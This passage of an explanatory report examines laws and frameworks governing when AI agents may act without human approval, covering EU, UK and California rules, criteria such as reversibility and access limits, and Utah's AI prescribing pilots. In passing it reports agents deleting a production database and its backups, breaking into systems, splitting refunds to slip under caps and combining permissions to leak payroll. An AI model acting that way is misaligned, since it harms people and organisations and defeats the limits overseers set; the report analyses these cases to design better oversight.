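Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from using AI to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Insurers can still let AI approve care. The rule does not cover everyone with private insurance, because employers' health plans that pay claims from their own funds mostly fall outside state insurance law.

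For other significant decisions, California relies more on individual choice. From 1 January 2027, regulations from the state's privacy agency will apply to businesses that use technology to make such decisions without human involvement in lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business must tell the person beforehand and usually let them opt out. Instead of the opt-out, it can often offer an appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. For many people the result will be similar to the British one, with AI deciding first and a human reviewing the case on request.

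In 2025 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have barred all employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. He thought its restrictions were too broad because they would also have affected harmless tools, and he pointed to the privacy agency's forthcoming regulations. Those regulations require notice and choice, while the bill would have required human involvement. Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced Senate Bill 7, followed it with Senate Bill 947 early in 2026. Employers in California should check that bill's status before relying on the veto.

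### Designing systems that people can stop

The EU's AI Act does not require a human in the loop for most systems, though people often cite it as doing so. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits and the control of critical infrastructure. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

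A system can meet these requirements and still decide by itself. A recruitment system could reject applicants without anyone's approval, as long as a suitably trained employee monitored it and could intervene. In the terms used for AI agents, Article 14 mostly requires that a human can be on the loop. The employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act adds to that protection without replacing it.

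Article 14 does require human confirmation in one situation. If an AI system identifies someone from a distance by biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of amendments to the AI Act in June, and Cornelißen notes that the resulting delays took effect in July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A company that installs a recruitment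 system in December 2026 therefore has almost a year before Article 14 applies.

### What counts as a human decision?

All these rules depend on distinguishing a real human decision from a mere sign-off. The clearest European test comes from guidance that data protection regulators adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's result without actually influencing it, the decision is still solely automated. California's new regulations similarly require the reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

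The UK's 2025 Act gives little guidance on what "meaningful human involvement" means, beyond requiring organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation, which could make the test stricter or looser. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to "take" the decision to suspend a courier, but does not specify how much that person must look at first.

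Courts can give these phrases some force. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the evidence. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. But the drivers had to win an appeal to establish this, years after they had lost their work.

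Most people never learn enough to bring such a case. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process. A patient whose request was rejected could not have known how long the doctor had spent on it, and journalists found out only because they obtained internal documents.

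The benefits officer who has 90 seconds for each refusal knows the rules and has the authority to disagree, so on paper she meets much of the European test. But she should fail it overall, because she can't consider all the relevant data in that time. The claimant sees only a letter with an officer's name on it. To challenge the refusal as automated, the claimant needs to know how many cases the officer handles, what appears on her screen and how often she changes the result. A regulator can demand those records if the office keeps them and the regulator has time to ask.

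These tests concern the reviewer's position, training and information, but none of them requires evidence that she catches mistakes. Even a regulator with all the records would therefore not be checking whether the review works. Anthropic's experiment showed that reviewers with full authority to refuse can still miss most dangerous commands. A legal duty to measure and report catch rates would be harder to meet just by signing off on decisions, and it would give claimants' lawyers figures to request.

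### What these rules leave out

Lawmakers wrote these rules separately but chose similar cases. The rules are strictest when a decision takes something away from a person. Only a human may suspend a courier and only a doctor may refuse an operation, but software can open the courier's account or approve the operation. This difference makes sense where a wrong approval mainly costs the organisation money, since organisations notice their own losses sooner than other people's.

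Lawmakers are also more willing to allow automation where a fixed rule determines the result. Section 35a makes this distinction explicitly, and the Californian rule on medical necessity makes a similar one by reserving clinical judgement for clinicians. This creates a difficulty for language models, because organisations increasingly use them for the kind of judgement that older software couldn't handle.

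Nearly all the rules protect individuals, and hardly any cover a company's own operations. When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, it made no decision about a person, so neither Article 22 nor its British successor required anyone's approval. The same is true of the outage that Kiro caused at Amazon and the runaway orders at Knight Capital. The agents that broke into Hugging Face may have violated other laws, but no rule in this group required a human to approve their actions. The AI Act's high-risk list does include the safety of infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but most business software has no such role.

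An agent can therefore do serious harm to people without making a legally relevant decision about them. Suppose an agent deletes a council's housing records, and 3,000 families wait an extra two months for a home, although nobody decided to refuse them one. The council may have breached its duty to keep personal data secure, and it may owe compensation, but any liability would follow only after the damage.

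Most small decisions about people don't legally require a human either. Being refused a £40 refund for a cracked kettle will rarely affect a customer as significantly as losing a job or a loan, so the shop's agent can usually refuse it without a human, even under the original Article 22. The customer still has a right to her money under ordinary consumer law. If the same agent closed her account and kept a balance of £2,000, the law would be much more likely to require a human.

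The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What the human must do | Main exceptions or limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Restricting, suspending or ending a platform worker's account or contract, or doing equivalent harm | Make the decision | None, but pay and the allocation of work are mostly outside it | National laws were due by 2 December; it is unclear how many states met the deadline |
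| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Make the decision, or reconsider it on request where the contract or consent exception applies | Necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or explicit consent | In force; the EU is negotiating changes |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person asks | Stricter rules for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
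| Germany, Administrative Procedure Act, section 35a | Formal decisions by public authorities | Decide wherever there is discretion or room for assessment | Separate laws for taxes and social benefits | In force since 2017 |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal decisions that affect people, including those AI only assists | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels | Lower impact levels; provinces and private companies | In force as government policy |
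| California, medical necessity law | Denying, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | A qualified health professional decides | Approvals; most self-funded employer plans | In force since January 2025 |
| California, privacy agency's regulations | Lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare decisions without human involvement | Often, hear an appeal in place of an opt-out | Several exceptions to the opt-out | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
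| California, Senate Bill 7 | Disciplining or dismissing workers | Would have had to take part in the decision | Not applicable | Vetoed in October 2025; a successor followed in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, such as systems for hiring, credit and benefits | Be able to oversee, override and stop the system | Prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification | Duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

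## What separates acceptable from unacceptable autonomy?

The law leaves most of what an AI agent does inside an organisation to the organisation's own judgement, including small refunds and changes to databases. Eight criteria can guide that judgement, and they work best for one kind of action at a time. The same agent may label support tickets and hold the password to the customer database, so a single judgement about the agent would be too strict for the labelling or too lenient for the database access.

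### Can the action be undone?

An organisation can tolerate more mistakes if it can reverse them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating security work, because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility is a property of the action itself, as *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so human approval doesn't make a deletion any less permanent.

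*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever runs the agent must be able to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An undo command alone doesn't make an action reversible. The paper sorts actions into five classes with default permissions. The shop examples in the table are not from the paper.

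| Class | What recovery takes | Default permission | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act alone | Reading an order |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved state | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note |
| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Paying a £40 refund by mistake |
| Hard to recover | Help from a person or outside body, or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Changing an employee's access rights |
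| Irreversible | No remedy works | Never act alone | Sending a customer's address to a stranger |

The best test of whether an agent's action can be undone is to undo it on a copy of the real system after other people have kept working in it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else then changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the later change in all eight trials. The restored file matched the original, so a check that only compared the two would have passed. A more careful method removed only the agent's edit when the later change was in a separate paragraph, and left the file alone when both changes were on the same line.

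Labels can also mislead. Sufi reviewed 148 of the scheme's draft ratings of agent tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, and agreed with only 75. Sufi moved nearly all the others to a stricter class. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count outsiders who might have noticed the change. An organisation should settle that question before it starts labelling.

### How bad could it get, and for whom?

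An organisation also needs to know the worst an action could do, because the average loss can be low even when one possible loss is ruinous. The worst case depends more on the agent's credentials than on its task. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the live database and its backups. A simple test is to give an engineer who did not build the agent an hour to write down the most damaging sequence of steps its access would allow.

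This criterion misleads when people count far-fetched harms. A wrongly labelled ticket could delay a warning about a faulty kettle, which could then burn down a house, and by that standard no agent would be allowed to sort tickets. The engineer should therefore have to describe a plausible sequence of events and say how likely each step is. The engineer should also record the number of people affected separately. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, treats leaked passwords as the same kind of harm whether one person or a thousand receives them, and records the number of recipients as scale.

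It also matters who would suffer the harm and whether they agreed to the risk. A shop can weigh the gain against the loss when it risks its own money, but it has less reason to be careful when the money belongs to its customers. To apply this criterion, the organisation identifies who would lose from a mistake and asks whether they know about the arrangement, can refuse it without giving up something they need, and share in the benefit.

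Formal consent is a poor test of whether autonomy is acceptable. A job applicant who ticks a box accepting automated assessment has agreed only because she wanted to apply. Conversely, a bank that blocks a stolen card at 3 a.m. has not asked the customer, who would almost certainly have said yes. The test should be whether the person affected would accept the arrangement if they understood it and had a real alternative. Published frameworks largely omit this test. Ghanem's five criteria don't cover whether the people at risk agreed, and neither do the two longer lists of risk factors discussed below.

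### Rules, judgement and checking

An organisation can test whether software applies a rule correctly if the rule fixes the answer. When the rule leaves room for judgement, there may be no agreed answer to test against, and the person affected has a stronger claim to have someone consider her circumstances. German administrative law draws the line between these two kinds of decision. A manual may make a decision look more mechanical than it is, so a better test than reading the manual is to have two experienced employees separately decide the same 50 past cases. If they often disagree, and carelessness doesn't explain it, the decision involves discretion.

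The amount of judgement a task requires can be a misleading guide to whether an AI should do it autonomously. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed rule, and the rule was unlawful. Wording a polite reply takes a lot of judgement, but usually nobody is worse off if an agent does it badly. The need for judgement is therefore a reason for caution mainly when the decision has serious consequences for someone.

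Cheap checking makes autonomy safer because the organisation can find mistakes without redoing the work. The check has to be independent of the agent, and Ghanem gives a way to measure that:

ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of other errors that it misses

Suppose a checker misses 30% of the agent's own errors but only 10% of errors that staff have planted. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 3, which means the checker and the agent tend to miss the same kinds of errors. A ratio of 1 would mean that they fail independently. Ghanem prefers conventional testing software and mathematical proof to a second AI model where they are available, because these methods don't learn from the same data as the agent.

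However, a result can pass a check and still be wrong if the check measures the wrong thing, such as a dashboard that counts complaints marked "resolved" rather than problems fixed. Checks can also come too late. A bank can easily find out whether a borrower repaid, but only after it has lent the money, and it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Noticing, stopping and objecting

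The longer a fault takes to notice and stop, the more errors accumulate. The organisation can measure this time in a drill by planting a harmless fault without telling the staff on duty, then timing the interval from the first wrong action to the last. The timing runs to the last action because work may continue after somebody presses the stop button. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that an agent queues under one limit. The agent's owner's system then lowers the limit, but the order still goes through because the program that sends it treats it as already approved.

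A good result in the drill does not protect against an action as fast as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds. Slower responses are not always safer, because if attackers are trying thousands of stolen passwords a minute, waiting for an employee to approve each block helps the attackers. Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier, by having a named person set limits within which the software may act quickly and can easily reverse anything it does. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already work this way when they approve a rule instead of every act under it.

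Contestability means that people affected by a decision can learn the reasons for it, object, and have someone with authority change it. They often know things the organisation doesn't. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests asking who may challenge an action, how they would identify it, who reviews the challenge and what remedy follows. An organisation can also test the process by having volunteers submit valid claims, deliberately refusing them, and measuring how many volunteers get the refusal corrected and how long it takes.

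Complaint figures are a poor substitute for such a test, because a low number may only mean that people didn't know they could object or had given up. Contestability also doesn't protect against actions that at first affect nobody in particular, such as a change to a shared database.

### Limits on access and spending

The agent's access and spending differ from the other criteria because the organisation chooses them. A decision about hardship will always involve judgement, but a shop can lower its agent's spending limit immediately. The agent must not be able to bypass that limit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends blocking a tool outright where possible instead of instructing the agent not to use it.

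One of its case studies is Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer. Special hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker who tricks it can't extract them.

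Staff should test such limits by trying to make the agent break them. Even a spending limit that passes this test controls only spending. Terminal 3's ceiling alone would not show that the right total had gone to the wrong people, and an agent with no budget can still leak a file or refuse a valid claim.

### Where the published frameworks disagree

One disagreement is over who decides how much autonomy is too much. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues describe the approach of ExxonMobil, the oil company where they all work. Assessors first grade what a system can do from one to five, and this grade sets the highest level of autonomy they will consider. They then choose a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. That level may not exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

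One system, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, could pursue its whole goal alone (level 4). It runs at level 3, where a supervisor approves important actions, because a badly chosen repair can corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act under supervision but is only allowed to advise, partly because engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

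A careful company with a lot to lose may set sensible limits this way, but a small firm can accept accountability for harm it could never pay for, and the people harmed have no say in what it accepts. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates issued by an independent body. A developer would submit an agent with an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy, and the body would run its own tests before certifying that level as the agent's maximum.

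Frameworks also differ on whether one bad score should determine an agent's risk tier. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the scale of potential harm and access to data. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, whatever its average. There is good reason for this rule, because an agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 for everything else averages only 1.17, which would make it look safe. Agents in the top tier are still allowed, but they need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and sometimes board approval.

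But all twelve dimensions have this power, so long-term memory counts as heavily as irreversible harm. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent, rating four as high risk, three as medium and none as low. A system that only advises a human decision-maker ranks as high risk because it may read regulated data, while an agent that makes payments ranks as medium. The payment agent also gets the lowest score for its authority to act, although their rubric reserves the highest score for the power to execute transactions. The scores are only examples, but they show how much the result depends on who fills in the form.

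Under Ghanem's more selective rule, software may act unsupervised only if the action can be undone quickly and automatically, has minor consequences, can be checked independently and gives attackers little opportunity to influence it. An action that fails one of these conditions may go ahead within fixed limits while a person supervises. If the consequences are serious or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review, a person must approve it first.

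Singapore's framework, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced in January, lists factors that affect how likely and how severe a failure would be, and leaves each organisation to decide how much remaining risk it can tolerate. For example, Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored its internal IT requests by severity, by reversibility and by whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent now handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

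Dayos puts password resets and access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi would have the agent ask for approval every time, because they class changes to access and credentials as hard to recover from. Their argument is better, because a company can cancel a password given to an impostor but can't take back the files the impostor has already read. Dayos audits a sample of these cases afterwards, which may be too late.

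The frameworks also disagree on how long a permission should last. Feng and colleagues' certificate covers a particular model, set of tools and setting, and the developer must renew it when any of these changes. Shajari would let permission shrink even when the agent stays the same. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. Those results no longer apply when prices swing violently, so the system lowers the agent's limits or requires a person's approval. It can raise the limits again later, but never above a ceiling that the person responsible has set. The system can react much faster than a certifying body, but only to conditions it has been set up to monitor.

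There is little evidence that any of these frameworks reduces harm. Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation to future work, Feng and colleagues offer a proposal, and Shajari tested a prototype that sent orders to a simulated broker. IMDA's case studies describe what companies set up but don't compare their failures before and after. Waghmare and Sufi say that their evidence doesn't show reduced harm in real use. For now, organisations have to choose between these frameworks by judging the reasoning behind them.

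### Which criteria should act as vetoes?

If a points system gives enough weight to speed and cost, they can outweigh almost any harm, and an agent may be allowed to do something terrible. But if every criterion is a veto, so that failing one rules an agent out, hardly any useful agent is acceptable. The strongest case for a veto is an action that is irreversible and could gravely harm people who did not agree to the risk.

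Savings are a poor reason for an organisation to remove a person who might prevent grave and permanent harm to someone who did not accept that risk. All three parts of that condition matter. A spelling mistake in a sent email can't be undone, but the harm is trivial. Freezing a bank account for ten minutes may alarm a customer who never agreed to it, but the bank can usually put it right. A patient might reasonably choose a surgical robot that works alone if it has a better record than the available surgeons, although a mistake could kill her. In each of these cases, there are benefits to weigh against the risk.

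This veto needs an exception for emergencies. A car that brakes automatically may injure someone behind it who never agreed to the risk, but waiting for the driver could kill a pedestrian. Requiring approval makes people less safe if the delay would probably cause harm as serious as a mistake by the software would, and tests show that the software does better than a person could in the time available. A deadline the organisation set for itself doesn't count as an emergency.

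An agent that can change its own permissions should also fail outright, because all its other limits then depend on its good behaviour. A system that makes significant decisions about people without giving them a way to object should fail too, since an organisation can nearly always provide one at modest cost.

The remaining criteria can offset one another. A result that is hard to check may be tolerable when little is at stake, and slow detection matters less if the agent can do only ten things a day. *Toward a Science of Intent* proposes that more serious actions should require greater confidence that the agent is authorised to take them, which is a sensible way to make these trade-offs. Software should check the vetoes first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks forbidden actions, then allows those on an approved list and sends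 everything else to a person. With this order, a mistake in the approved list can't override a veto.

### Five cases

The table applies all eight criteria to five actions. It assumes an ordinary private company whose agent is competent but makes occasional mistakes.

| | Sorting support tickets | Refunds up to £50 | Changing a production database | Rejecting job applicants | Dismissing an employee |
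|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it be undone? | Yes, by moving the ticket | Mostly, at a known cost | Sometimes; deletions may be permanent | Only until someone else has the job | Partly; reinstatement comes late |
| Worst credible outcome | An urgent complaint waits | Many false claims paid in a day | Business stops and records are lost | A whole group is shut out | Lost income, home or reputation |
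| Who bears it, and did they agree? | Customers, slightly | Mainly the shop | The firm and customers it never asked | Applicants with no real choice | The employee, who did not agree |
| Rule or judgement? | Mostly rule | Mostly rule | Judgement for unusual changes | Mostly judgement | Mostly judgement |
| Cheap to check? | Yes, by sample | Yes, against orders and deliveries | Partly, by tests on a copy | No | No |
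| Time to notice and stop | Hours | Hours, with a daily cap | Possibly too long, even at seconds | Months, or never | Noticed at once, but the harm has begun |
| Can people object? | Yes, by writing again | Yes, if staff reconsider refusals | Rarely; they may not know | Weakly; they seldom know the reason | Yes, but slowly |
| Do access limits help? | Yes; it can only set labels | Yes, a great deal | Yes; it can lose the power to delete | Very little | Very little |
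| Verdict | Allow | Allow within caps; staff reconsider disputed refusals | Allow changes with a tested undo; a person approves the rest | A person decides, except on plain factual requirements | A person decides |
| Deciding criterion | Size of the worst outcome | Limits on spending | Reversibility | Whether the result can be checked | Grave harm to someone who did not agree |

Sorting tickets is the easy case only while the agent can do nothing but set labels. If it could also close tickets, it might mistakenly close a complaint that no one had read, and the company would have to go through the tickets again.

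The caps provide most of the safety for refunds. The agent may misjudge a photograph of a cracked kettle, but it can't pay more than £50, and the shop knows the most it could lose in a day. Refusals need separate treatment because a mistaken refusal harms the customer and benefits the shop.

The database case shows why a company should judge each type of action separately rather than approve or reject the whole agent. Adding an empty column to a table is usually easy to reverse, and an engineer can test it on a copy first. Deleting a table is harder to reverse, especially if the same credentials give access to the backups. The company should remove the agent's permission to delete and give it to a person who first sees a plain description of what will be lost.

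Rejecting applicants is the hardest case to judge. One rejection is usually less serious than a dismissal, and human recruiters make many mistakes too. But the company never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, so a system could turn away good candidates for years without anyone noticing. Software can safely enforce a requirement such as a valid driving licence, provided applicants can correct an error. Someone has to read the applications to judge anything beyond such requirements. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, requires human approval at shortlisting and final selection. That protects applicants only if recruiters look beyond the top of the software's ranking. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter reads only the 30 highest-ranked applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 970 people.

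Dismissal meets the conditions for a veto. Even a rule that seems fixed, such as dismissal after three unexplained absences, can go badly wrong if the employee was unconscious in hospital. An employer can reinstate her after an appeal, but she may have lost her flat by then. The decision can wait for a manager, and if an employee is dangerous, the company can suspend her access to the building in the meantime.

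### When permitted actions add up

Judging actions one at a time has a serious weakness, because many small reversible actions can add up to an irreversible result. Suppose the shop's purchasing agent moves its repair work, one £200 order at a time, from a local workshop to a cheaper firm abroad. At first it could move any of these orders back, but after a year the workshop has closed and the shop can no longer return the work to it.

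*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which is about military agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to reverse, and the agent must stop and ask a person once the running total reaches a set limit:

score of action 1 + score of action 2 + … ≥ budget

If each action scores 0.02 and the budget is 1, the agent stops after 50 actions. This would catch a steady accumulation of slightly irreversible steps, such as emails to customers. But it would miss the loss of the workshop, because each order seems fully reversible and scores zero, so the total never rises. The shop would do better to monitor the workshop directly, for instance by requiring a manager's decision before the workshop's share of repairs falls below half.

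An agent may also split a task to stay under a limit. If it can pay £50 at a time and a customer is owed £300, it can make six payments. This can happen without any intent to deceive if the agent retries after a failed payment and finds that smaller amounts go through. The limit should therefore apply to the order, the customer and the day as well as to each payment. At 500 refunds a day, a £50 limit per payment allows £25,000 in total, while a daily cap of £5,000 would stop the agent much sooner. The payment system has to keep the count, because the agent could lose or reset its own. These caps won't stop a fraudster with a hundred accounts unless the shop also notices that the refunds go to the same bank account.

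Several permitted agents can together do something that none of them may do alone. One agent may read salary records but not send email, and another may send email but not read salary records. If the first saves a summary in a folder that the second can open, the two can leak the company's payroll. Liu and colleagues miss this problem when they give a group of agents the risk tier of its riskiest member, because two medium-risk agents can make a high-risk pair. Zheng and colleagues are right to assess the combined system. In their drilling-data example, each specialist agent was capable of level 3, but together they reached level 4.

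Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that takes earlier actions into account. Once an agent has read data, the rule treats sending anything to an unapproved destination as irreversible, so a person has to approve it. They applied the rule to recordings of agents under attack. It would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separated reading from writing. It added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 ordinary runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating visits to web pages as a possible data leak, and the recordings were of a single older model, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The rule also follows one session at a time, so it would probably miss the payroll leak unless the company linked the two agents' records.

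A cautious organisation can treat all agents that share files or messages as one agent with their combined permissions, and apply the eight criteria to that combined agent. If the result is unacceptable, it can separate them. This won't reveal every problem. IMDA warns that an agent told to settle complaints quickly may offer refunds that another agent, told to protect revenue, then blocks. Neither agent has exceeded its authority, but the company has broken a promise to the customer. Pricing agents at different companies might also learn to keep prices high without being told to, and no single company could discover this by examining its own permissions. Shajari leaves the problem of combined actions to future work.

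### Reversible for whom?

Companies usually judge whether an action is reversible by whether they can undo it in their own systems. If a company's agent closes a customer's account by mistake, an employee can reopen it with one click, and the account will appear in the log as fully restored. But by then the customer's rent payment may have failed, or she may have missed a flight because she couldn't open her ticket. *AURA-Eval* distinguishes whether someone can restore the data from whether anyone can undo the consequences.

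Organisations can judge whether a decision is reversible by comparing how long a correction takes with how long the affected person can wait. If a benefits office needs 30 days to review a suspended payment and the claimant's rent is due in five, the suspension is effectively irreversible for her, even if she eventually receives every pound. The office can hire enough reviewers to answer within five days, or keep paying until the review is over. If it does neither, a person should decide before the payment stops.

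## How can autonomy be widened as evidence builds up?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes may warrant more freedom than one that often does. Under staged permission, a person approves every action at first, and the agent gets more freedom only after it has built up a good record. If its performance gets worse, a person reviews every action again. A ban would rule out giving the agent more freedom even if it performed well, while having no restrictions would let an organisation do so without any evidence.

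### Acne treatment in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health company, began a one-year pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Prescribing normally requires a state licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can relax such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, and extend this twice, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees.

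KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a service that costs patients $4.99 a month. Patients answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses these, recommends a treatment and checks on the patient every week. A clinician takes over if the treatment isn't working. The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and may not prescribe tablets. Fixed rules block or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

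Oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, the state requires two independent physicians to approve every prescription before a pharmacy receives it. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. This stage lasts until the 500th patient, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL it would cover roughly the next 500. After that, physicians check only a sample, which is weekly according to Bruce, but monthly and at least 10% of cases according to the state's FAQ.

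To reach the second stage, the AI must have treated enough patients, agreed with the physicians in at least 95% of cases, and never missed a "hard stop", meaning one of the fixed rules, such as the one on pregnancy. The FAQ says this record must cover "hundreds of cases", which is hard to reconcile with 100 patients unless repeat prescriptions count separately.

The number of cases matters because 95% agreement over only 100 cases is a fairly loose test. An AI with a true agreement rate of 90% would still pass about 6% of the time. Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI is right. Having two physicians helps because the state can see how often they agree with each other. If they agree in only 93% of cases, an AI that falls just short of 95% may be no worse than another physician.

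Acne is a sensible place to start because the wrong cream usually causes only some irritation and a few wasted weeks, so the state can learn from mistakes without much harm to patients. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza, but a good record with adult acne would provide little evidence about either.

### Renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions

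Utah's earlier scheme carries more risk. Since January 2026 people there have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4 and covers about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians approve the first 250 requests in each group of medicines and review the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone unless its own rules call for a clinician, although the state says physicians will continue to check a random sample.

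TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

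An agreement rate of 91% would fail the test that Utah later set for Nolla. Doctronic has reported 97% agreement and no adverse events. The two figures may cover different periods or count disagreements differently, but a company that can choose how to define disagreement will tend to choose a definition that makes its results look better.

According to later data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic reported, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and had safety concerns. How worrying this is depends on how many renewals they reviewed, since 13 out of 300 would be more than 4%, but 13 out of 2,000 would be under 1%.

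In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the first stage, but the board was also worried about the later ones. The American College of Physicians also opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a request for more medicine can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the licensing board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription.

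A harder problem is that some of the medicines require blood tests, and nothing in the public documents shows that the AI can see the results. A commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, warns that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Missing data could distort the pilot's evidence as well as harm patients, because physicians judged renewals using the information that the AI had gathered. If nobody has recorded that a patient's kidneys are failing, the AI and the physician may both approve her renewal, and this will appear as a success in the pilot's statistics. Some physicians did ask for laboratory results, so they noticed at least part of what was missing.

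The state has since tightened the scheme. It removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats. Moving to the second stage now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. Under the old rule, the AI could have gained the freedom to renew blood thinners after hundreds of routine renewals for blood pressure.

It is less clear what patients gain in return for the risk. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages. Putting safety first is reasonable, but the state should decide in advance how much benefit would justify moving to the last stage, since an AI that refers most requests to a physician saves little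 work.

### How California issued and withdrew permits for driverless cars

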